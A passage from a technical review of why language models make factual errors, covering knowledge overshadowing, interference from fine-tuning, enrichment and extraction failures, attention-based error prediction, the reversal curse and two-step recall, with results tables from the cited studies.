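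This error can involve papers as well as people. When asked to summarise a paper from its web address, GPT-4o instead described the well-known paper on Adam, a method for training neural networks. It still produced "Adam" when the prompt contained only fragments of the address and either random tokens or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could compare these triggers with the data. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the training documents containing it also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The documents ran to 4,096 tokens, so a trigger and an answer could be far apart. The correlation also does not prove that removing the documents would remove the error. Still, this result links particular mistakes to the training text, which the Ganor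 example does not.

### Frequent facts that hide rare ones

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "Machine learning" had more influence on the answer than "African", an effect they call knowledge overshadowing. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had proposed testing for this effect by deleting the rarer condition from the prompt and checking whether the predicted answers change. If they hardly change, the condition had little influence.

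Zhang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The statements were divided into pairs of groups. The two groups in each pair shared a sequence of tokens but differed in other tokens, which determined the answer. An English equivalent would be "Happy New" leading to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leading to "Day". One group was 2 to 100 times as common as the other, and the data contained no false statements.

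The measure of error, R, was the rate at which models gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which they gave it correctly to the common prompt. It followed

R = α log(P/P_c)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The error also rose with the logarithm of the relative length of the shared text. The fitted laws predicted error rates in fine-tuned models, which had received further training on a smaller dataset, with an average relative error of 8%.

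Larger models did worse, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity, since they have more dimensions and parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress the data more effectively and so absorb rare cases into common patterns. Their result concerns competition between paired statements in artificial data, and it does not imply that larger models make more factual errors overall.

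They could often recover the right answer without retraining. Their method runs the prompt both with and without the overshadowed words, and scores most of the candidate tokens by

log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | prompt without those words)

The subtraction removes the advantage that a popular answer has regardless of whether the rare condition is present. On a test set of overshadowed facts, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6% to 49.5%, and that of a Llama 2 7B chat model from 20.8% to 46.8%. In the cases it corrected, the rare condition had already made the right answer more likely, but not enough to make it the most likely answer.

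### New facts that damage old ones

Interference can also make a model lose facts it used to state correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on a separate set of known facts first rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy on the separate set ended at 96%.

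To find out why, they taught the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had city-like names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points.

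They then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the city-like names with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer states for each kind of name were to its states for real cities. The table shows these similarities and the loss of accuracy after training on 10,000 new facts.

| Form of the new names | Mean similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts, in percentage points |
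|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory like the one above. To a first approximation, a training step on a new fact j changes the logit of an answer y for an old subject h by

η × (u_y · (u_j − ū)) × (k_j · k_h)

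Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_j are the output embeddings of the answer y and the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output embedding under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity of the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its prediction for Milan towards Greece, whereas teaching it a fact about an identifier with a dissimilar key has little effect on Milan.

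The same account predicts that facts with a small lead over their competitors will be lost more easily. The results fit this prediction: facts that the model had known under only some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with about 13 for well-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, so it predicts which facts are more vulnerable but not the exact rates.

The same model could hold both the old and the new facts, so lack of capacity cannot explain most of the damage that ordinary training did to the old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the model's own earlier output probabilities, accuracy on known facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights worked much less well.

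Accuracy on the old facts was 93% after training only the attention layers and 78% after training only the MLP layers. But the attention-only model had learned just 1% of the new facts, compared with 94% for the MLP-only model. Across all the variants, accuracy on the old facts fell more when the model had learned more new ones, so the 93% result doesn't show that attention is immune to interference.

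The original training mixes text about famous and obscure people throughout, which gives repeated chances to correct an overlap. A short fine-tuning run on new facts, however, may include nothing about Milan that would correct it.

### Do similar embeddings cause the error?

The claim that models confuse things with similar embeddings can refer to the input table or to later hidden states. Similarity in the table is the weaker explanation. Sun and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of several tokens in OLMo-7B's table, including "died" for "born", "after" for "before", and "5" for "6". If closeness in the table were enough to cause an error, models would constantly mix up births and deaths. The tracing method also relies on the wrong answer becoming weaker when a replacement from the table removes an important cue.

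In Zhang and colleagues' artificial statements, the distinguishing tokens were random, so there was no built-in reason for the rare token's row to resemble the common one's. Shared context and unequal frequency were still enough to produce the error. The shared context probably made the later states similar, but the experiment did not measure them. The two Elons have the same first-name tokens, so the rows for that name are identical rather than similar, and the network has to distinguish the men by the surrounding text.

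The experiment with invented cities is the best evidence that contextual states have an effect, because the damage increased with the states' similarity while the number of new facts and the form of the question stayed the same. But the city-like names also contained more tokens from real city names, so shared tokens and similar states increased together. The four kinds of name kept the same order of similarity in every layer except the earliest ones, which favours the later states as the explanation. A cleaner test would use names that share no tokens but produce similar states.

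Frequency also matters, but its effect depends on which frequency one counts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists until a final fact ruled one out. When models had only the two names to choose from, their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

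Missing knowledge did not account for all of these errors. In its low-thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

Hu and colleagues found that errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone does not seem to explain them. This held in all eight model settings, with fame estimated from the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous, and 13.5% otherwise. One possible reason is that models have more information about famous scientists and can more easily use the final fact to rule them out.

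Hu and colleagues suggest that the competition comes from specific associations, such as the one between a scientist and an award, although they could not count these in the models' training data. The matrix W would then have a separate strength f for each stored fact instead of one for each person. They could not test whether similarity increased the error rate, because every pair in their questions was similar.

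Ganor and Musk share a first name and an occupation, and Musk is far more famous, so the Ganor prompt cannot show which of these factors led to "Musk". The output layer's preference for common answers and the model's recognition of a familiar name could also contribute. Varying the first name, the occupation and the competitor's fame separately across many such prompts would help distinguish these causes.

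## Wrong birthplaces and authors: missing information or failed selection

A model can also identify the right person but state a false fact about him. Darrell Nulisch is a blues singer from Dallas, but the chat version of Llama 2 7B completed the prompt "Darrell Nulisch originates from" with "Chicago". The early layers may never have added "Dallas" to their representation of the singer, or they may have added it, only for "Chicago" to overtake it later, when attention heads passed information to the final position.

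In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations for tens of thousands of wrong answers. Using the account of recall as enrichment followed by extraction, they asked which step had failed.

### What the MLP layers had retrieved

The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", with the answer "Dutch". Yu and colleagues kept twelve relations, including native language, capital, record label and headquarters, in which each subject has a single answer. With several wordings per fact, this gave about 80,000 prompts. The twelve don't include authors or birthplaces, although birthplaces appear among the paper's examples.

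They ran the prompts through the Llama 2 chat model, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They counted only capitalised tokens as possible answers, and marked an answer wrong if the most likely of these tokens did not match the beginning of the right answer.

To sort the errors, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the last token of the subject's name and recorded the best rank that any layer gave the true answer. If that rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens in Llama 2 and 502 in the other models), they assumed that the MLP layers had supplied the answer and called the error an extraction failure. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment failure. In the vast majority of correctly answered prompts, the answer did reach the top 1%, which gives the threshold some support.

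| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this measure, the right answer was among those the MLP layers promoted more strongly in over three quarters of Llama 2's errors. These errors include Nulisch, Chicago, and the answer that Anti Cimex, a Swedish company, came from France. In many extraction failures, the model ignored the relation and produced a word closely tied to the subject, sometimes the subject's own name. Answers in enrichment failures tended to be less related to the subject. For example, the model gave Japan as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry.

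Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly the attention output at the final position favoured the right answer over other attributes of the subject. It favoured the right answer less strongly in both groups of errors than in correct answers. Attention heads can hardly extract an answer that the earlier layers did not supply, so an enrichment failure also looks like an attention failure if one examines only the later layers.

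### Changing one layer at a time

If the two groups of errors have different causes, they should respond to changes in different parts of the network. Yu and colleagues tested this with three runs of each prompt. In the ordinary run, they measured the model's preference for its wrong answer as

y = log [p(wrong answer) ÷ p(right answer)]

In the second run, they added random noise to the subject's input embeddings and kept the noise samples that lowered y. In the third, they swapped the output of one layer between the ordinary run and the noisy one and measured the change in y.

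The largest effects came from the lower MLP layers at the subject's name for enrichment failures and from the upper attention layers at the final position for extraction failures, which agrees with the sorting by rank. However, the test covered only MLP outputs at the subject and attention outputs at the final position, so it could not have detected a cause elsewhere, such as in a late MLP layer at the final position.

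According to the paper's appendix, about 71% of the noise samples lowered y, and those samples reduced it from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer typically went from about 120,000 times as likely as the right one to about 10 times as likely. The wrong answer was still well ahead in a typical noisy run, although Yu and colleagues describe these runs as truthful. Noise can lower y by destroying the evidence for "Chicago" without adding any for "Dallas". The experiment is therefore better evidence about which layers carry the preference for the wrong answer than about which layers would give the right answer if they worked properly.

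The two groups also differed on measures that do not depend on reading the middle layers. One was the inner product between the input embeddings of the subject and of each answer. In extraction failures, it averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In enrichment failures, the averages were 0.81 and 0.47. The average was higher for the wrong answer in both groups, but this does not show that the embedding table caused the errors, because the same training text shapes both the table and the later layers. An inner product also grows with the length of the vectors, so it does not measure similarity alone.

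Noise also affected the two groups differently. In enrichment failures, 86% of noise samples failed to make the model prefer the right answer, compared with 45% in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction failure the model has already retrieved the right answer and is one step away from choosing it.

The models' uncertainty did little to distinguish enrichment failures from extraction failures. The paper's text describes models as less certain in enrichment failures, but its table gives those errors a slightly lower average entropy (4.54, against 4.76 for extraction failures), which indicates more certainty.

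### How separate contributions add up to an answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several groups of heads each raise the scores of many candidate answers, and the right answer scores highest because more than one group supports it. The word "extraction" suggests a more orderly process, in which a head selects the requested attribute from among the subject's attributes.

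Their method, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that layers and heads add their outputs together. It calculates how much a head adds to the logit of token t by attending to position j:

contribution = αⱼ (vⱼ W_O) · u_t ÷ s

Here αⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector there, u_t is the output embedding of the token, and s is the scaling applied before the output. Summing the contributions separately for the words of the subject's name and the words of the relation shows how much of a candidate's support comes from each.

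Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts in ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and found four sources of support:

- Subject heads take nearly all their contribution from the name. They extract the same attributes whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still pushes up "basketball".
- Relation heads take nearly all their contribution from the words of the relation. After "is in the country of" they push up many countries, with little regard for the subject.
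- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the final position raise a whole class of answers, such as sports or cities, without favouring the right one.

Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head for a given relation if the name contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation words, and as a relation head if the relation words contributed more than ten times as much as the name. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

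The lower-ranked answers show both influences. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked France first, then Belgium, which is the right type of answer for the wrong subject, and then Paris, which is a true attribute of the tower but not a country. For the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor, it ranked Cambridge first, followed by Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

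A sum like this can also favour a wrong answer. The following contributions for the Nulisch prompt are invented:

| Candidate | From the name | From the relation words and MLP layers | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Chicago | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| blues | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The name alone gives the most support to "blues", which is true of Nulisch but does not answer the question. The name gives Dallas 0.4 more support than Chicago. The relation words give Chicago 0.7 more support than Dallas, perhaps because texts more often describe people as coming from Chicago. The selection margin is therefore 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the model prints "Chicago".

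No single head malfunctioned in this example. Richer information about Nulisch would have corrected the answer, for instance if the name had contributed 2.4 to Dallas, and so would a weaker general preference for Chicago. Whether the error counts as missing information or failed selection depends on which of these contributions one takes as normal.

Chughtai and colleagues did not test this directly. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest logits, and it usually came first. Their results show that the contributions add up in correct answers, and that wrong candidates receive some of the same support. It is reasonable to infer that an ordinary factual error arises when a wrong candidate gets the largest total. This would also explain why Yu and colleagues saw models ignore the relation in extraction failures, since subject heads respond to the name regardless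 of the question. But direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output, not any effect a head has by changing the input of later layers.

### Weak attention to the subject as a warning sign

Attention heads can pass on very little information from a name if they hardly attend to it. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) examined whether weak attention goes together with errors. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must meet. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the period, and naming a book that violates either one is a factual error.

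"Attention Satisfies: A Constraint-Satisfaction Lens on Factual Errors of Language Models" uses more than 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, covering topics including film directors, song performers, book authors, basketball players' birth years and Nobel laureates' birthplaces. For each prompt, it measures the attention from the final position to the constraint tokens, such as a player's name, in every head of a Llama 2 model. Simple classifiers then estimate from these attention weights alone whether the model's answer is correct.

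The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on the seven single-constraint datasets. The scores are AUROC values, which measure how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Question about | Model's accuracy | Attention | Confidence | Both together |
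|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Founding year of a football team | 13% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Director of a film | 58% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Performer of a song | 22% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Headquarters | 61% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mother tongue | 48% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Citizenship | 63% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Attention predicted errors much better than chance in every case. It was a clearly better predictor than confidence for citizenship and mother tongue, but a worse one for films and songs. For the 7B and 13B models, attention in the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as attention in all of them, so errors could be predicted before the model finished processing. Unlike the overall probability of an answer, attention can also indicate which constraint the model is likely to violate, for instance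 that it will get the author wrong but not the period.

High attention did not guarantee a correct answer. Of the fifth of basketball answers that the attention classifier rated most reliable, 47% were wrong, compared with 95% of the fifth it rated least reliable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that attention does not explain all the failures.

The weak attention in these results may reflect either failed extraction or weak enrichment. The model computes the key at the subject from the subject's state, so if the early layers have added little to the state of an obscure player, the key may match the heads' queries only weakly. Consistent with this, attention weights alone predicted how well known a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three sizes of Llama 2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers improved, so the direction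 of causation remains unclear.

### How much the split depends on the measurement

The percentages reported by Yu and colleagues depend on the 1% threshold. A stricter threshold would reclassify some extraction failures as enrichment failures. The threshold is also fairly easy to pass, because one good rank in any layer is enough. If a token's ranks were random and independent across the 32 layers of Llama 2, the token would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, of reaching the top 1% at least once. Real layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Many answers in ParaRel are common words like "English" or "France", which a layer may rank highly for a great many subjects, so their presence in the top 1% does not prove that the model had linked them to the subject.

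Other measurement errors would inflate the count of enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens can miss information in early layers. A reading of MLP outputs also leaves out the attention heads that Geva and colleagues found to store facts themselves.

The choice of token position also affects the measurement. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama 2's attention was very low on "Jr." and highest on "Oubre", which is why Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens of a name. Researchers who read only the last token could classify such a player's attributes as missing.

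The results for GPT-J and Pythia are the clearest reason for caution. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it lacks general knowledge compared with newer models. Yet GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B are similar in size, were trained on the same public collection of text and answered about the same share of prompts correctly, with GPT-J slightly ahead. It therefore seems unlikely that GPT-J would lack the information in 67% of its errors and Pythia in only 30%. The two models may distribute recall differently over their layers, or the logit lens may work better on one of them.

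Some of the errors are not clearly errors. Llama 2 continued "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", which counted as a wrong country of origin, although a month fits the sentence. In the same list of examples, "New" counted as a wrong location for the headquarters of Asprey, a London jeweller. "New" could begin "New York", but also "New Bond Street", the London street where Asprey long had its main shop. Both cases were classed as enrichment failures. For Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace, only "Germany" counted as correct and "Russia" counted as wrong, although he was born in St Petersburg.

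An apparent failure of recall may be a failure to answer in the expected form. A later study, *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before a round of fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards under exact matching. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers. These figures concern fine-tuned models and full answers, so they do not give an error rate for ParaRel.

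### A successful repair does not show where the error began

Yu and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a repair. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, and added a term to the training objective. This term rewards MLP outputs that give the right answer a higher probability when read through the logit lens, and attention outputs that favour the right answer over the model's earlier wrong one.

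They tested the result on reworded versions of the training questions and on questions the model had answered correctly before. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each cell gives the accuracy on the reworded questions, then the share of formerly correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
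|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 41.8% / 82.3% | 47.6% / 95.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% / 89.9% | 46.9% / 92.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 34.4% / 86.0% | 43.8% / 89.4% |

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the added term raised accuracy by about 4 points in Llama 2 and GPT-J and by 11 in Pythia. It also corrected more errors than ordinary fine-tuning and, in most cases, did less damage to other answers.

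The repair is weak evidence for two causes of error. The training supplied the right answers and the test used reworded questions with the same answers, so a model could pass by learning a fact it had never stored. The method also treated every error alike and applied both changes in layers 20 to 25, although the patching test had linked enrichment failures to lower MLP layers. A better experiment would repair the MLP layers and attention separately, and check whether each repair works mainly on the errors attributed to that component.

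There is a more general reason not to infer a cause from a repair. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the layers where causal tracing locates a fact with the layers where one can change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and the editing method ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. For example, an edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored success as the share of the possible increase in probability that the new answer achieved:

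score = (p_after − p_before) ÷ (1 − p_before)

Edits to GPT-J generally did not work better in layers with a larger tracing effect, although they should if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

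Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained, even where the choice of layer explained much less than it did for ROME.

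Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. This is compatible with Hochman and colleagues' later finding that a second set of layers can often retrieve the same fact. In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing does show where a model carries information during a run, but that differs from where an intervention works best. By the same reasoning, patching can correctly identify layers that contribute to "Chicago" without identifying the layers that engineers should retrain.

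### What newer models add

All the models discussed so far date from 2023 or earlier. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set the outputs of several adjacent MLP layers to zero and measured how far the log-probability of a token fell. The effect on factual answers was largest when they zeroed layers 12 to 18 in Llama and Qwen, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. These layers contributed a lot to names, numbers and other factual tokens, but almost nothing to words like "the" and "of".

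This supports the idea that MLP layers supply facts, but it complicates the idea of an enrichment failure. Ryu and colleagues found that unusually large MLP contributions were more frequent for wrong tokens than for correct ones. If wrong answers came mainly from MLP layers that had retrieved nothing, those contributions should be small. Evidently, MLP layers can also strongly promote a wrong answer by supplying false information, which can't be distinguished from missing information by looking only at the rank of the right answer.

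Ryu and colleagues used such spikes to steer the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.1, penalising them raised a score for factual precision in longer texts from 47.1 to 67.2, but exact matches on Natural Questions fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. A spike can therefore signal a possible error, but it does not reliably show whether a statement is true.

It also looks less certain that early MLP layers handle enrichment and late attention handles extraction. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen2.5 7B, the heads that respond more to recall than to reasoning are mostly in the shallower layers. Disabling the components that respond more to recall lowered accuracy on factual questions by about 15%, compared with 2% for a random set of the same size. The study used only 30 factual questions, so this is a difference of a few answers.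 The results are consistent, though, with the earlier finding by Choe and colleagues that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen-based models than in GPT or Llama.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also divides errors into two types, but by whether the wrong answer draws on what the model has learned about the subject, rather than by whether the right answer was available. Errors that do draw on it are called associated errors, and wrongly giving "Chicago" as a blues singer's birthplace would probably count as one. The model's internal states during these errors are similar to those during correct recall, because the model retrieves real information about the subject in both cases. Detectors that rely on internal states therefore perform poorly on associated errors, with AUROC values of about 0.48 to 0.69 in a Llama model. The attention classifiers of Yuksekgonul and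 colleagues also rely on internal states, so their good average results may depend on how many errors involve subjects about which the model has learned little.

Another approach uses no internal measurements, so it needs neither a threshold nor a logit lens. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly without further training. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Under this definition, the result depends on which other wordings the researcher tries. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) adds that a right answer may exist only among a model's improbable outputs, where a few attempts would miss it.

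Behavioural tests like this can be run on models whose weights are not public. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports one such test on GPT-5.2 and attributes more than 70% of the model's errors to facts it had encoded but failed to recall. The figure is similar to the share of extraction failures in Llama 2, but the two studies measured different things. Behavioural tests also cannot show whether a recall failure begins in the early MLP layers, in attention or in the final competition between logits.

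## Reversed and two-step questions about facts the model has learned

A model may get a fact right when asked one question and wrong when asked another. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Such a pair of answers shows that the model has learned something about the fact, but does not explain why it can use the fact for only one question.

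### Facts stored in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 resulting parent-child pairs and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

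GPT-4's training text is not public, so the celebrity test can't show how often the model had seen each order. Berglund and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and worded each fact 30 ways without changing that order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave the right answer to new questions.

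| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When models were trained on sentences that put the name before the description, prompting them with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts in both orders did not help. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the models do not lack the logic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every statement has a valid reverse. For example, "Cruise is an actor" does not imply that any given actor is Cruise. The invented descriptions avoided this problem because each fitted only one person.

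If a model looks up attributes with the subject's name as the key, this asymmetry is to be expected. In the simple associative memory used earlier to explain interference, learning that A is B adds one term to the matrix:

W = v_B k_Aᵀ

Multiplying W by the key for A, which has length 1, gives v_B, the stored information about B. Multiplying it by the key for B gives

W k_B = (k_A · k_B) v_B

Querying the memory with the key for B returns at most a weaker copy of v_B, which contains nothing that would produce the name A. To answer the reversed question, the memory needs a second term, v_A k_Bᵀ. The transpose of W would lead from B back to the key for A, but a transformer never runs a layer backwards. *DiffER* (2026) likewise describes MLP layers as one-way memories in which reaching a value does not activate its key.

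Ordinary training does not supply the second term. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" changes the weights only to make B more likely after A, regardless of whether the model will later have to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. After training on forward statements alone, the part of the weight matrix needed to answer reversed questions is zero, so the right name gets the same score as every other candidate. This agrees with Berglund and colleagues' measurements in GPT-3.

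### How far training has removed the problem

The most direct remedy is to train on facts stated in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that this made accuracy on forward and reversed questions nearly identical. Its controlled experiments also indicate that models fail on reversed questions because of word order, not because they misunderstand inverse relations such as parent and child.

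Web text states many well-known facts in both orders. But most facts appear rarely, so some appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

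Changing what the model has to predict can also help. A masked language model fills in a gap using the words on both sides. A left-to-right model can get similar practice if a copy of the statement with a word blanked out comes before the full statement. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two methods on facts that the models had seen in only one direction. On the invented celebrities, a masked model answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and a left-to-right model with blanked copies answered 45.0%, while standard training gave results near zero. When A was never blanked out, so that the models never had to work it out from B, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods.

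They also looked for signs that the successful models had joined the two directions into one fact. In the MLP layers, the states for "A is B" and its reverse remained far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. This fits a memory that stores the two directions as separate terms, v_B k_Aᵀ and v_A k_Bᵀ. The distance measurements covered only 20 facts, and the two directions could still be linked nonlinearly.

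The problem is much smaller in current models but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had evidently learned and 74% of reversed ones.

### Two lookups in one pass

A question can also combine two facts that the model knows in the right direction. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this without writing out the intermediate step.

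Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. In this network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together raised the score of "Austin". The researchers tested this account on Claude itself. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

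The substitute network also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model evidently combines a two-step computation with a learned association between the two cities. Therefore, a correct answer to a two-step question does not prove that the model took both steps.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to exclude such shortcuts. They built 82,020 two-step prompts from the database Wikidata, including "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To reach the answer, Yoko Ono, the model has to first identify John Lennon, the "bridge entity". For each model, they dropped prompts that it could answer with part of the question missing, for instance if it answered "Yoko Ono" when asked only for "the spouse of Imagine".

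The researchers checked when the model had identified Lennon by inserting the model's intermediate states into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever entity a state represents. They compared two-step prompts that the model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it could complete each half separately.

The bridge entity could be read from the state at the end of "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. It usually first appeared in the early layers, while the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the average layers were 8.9 for the bridge entity and 13.5 for the answer when the model answered correctly, and 11.9 and 17.2 when it did not.

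Biran and colleagues propose that these models sometimes find the bridge entity too late. A question that names John Lennon activates information about him in the early layers. If the model has to infer Lennon from "Imagine", it may not represent him until after those layers. The later layers then have to find his spouse, but may not store that fact.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases.

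### Sending a late state back to an early layer

If the second lookup comes too late, running a later state through the early layers again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, a form of activation patching that moves a state from a later layer to an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt. The method adds no new facts and does not change the weights.

The table shows the share of failed prompts for which at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

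| Model | State moved at the end of the first entity | State moved at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
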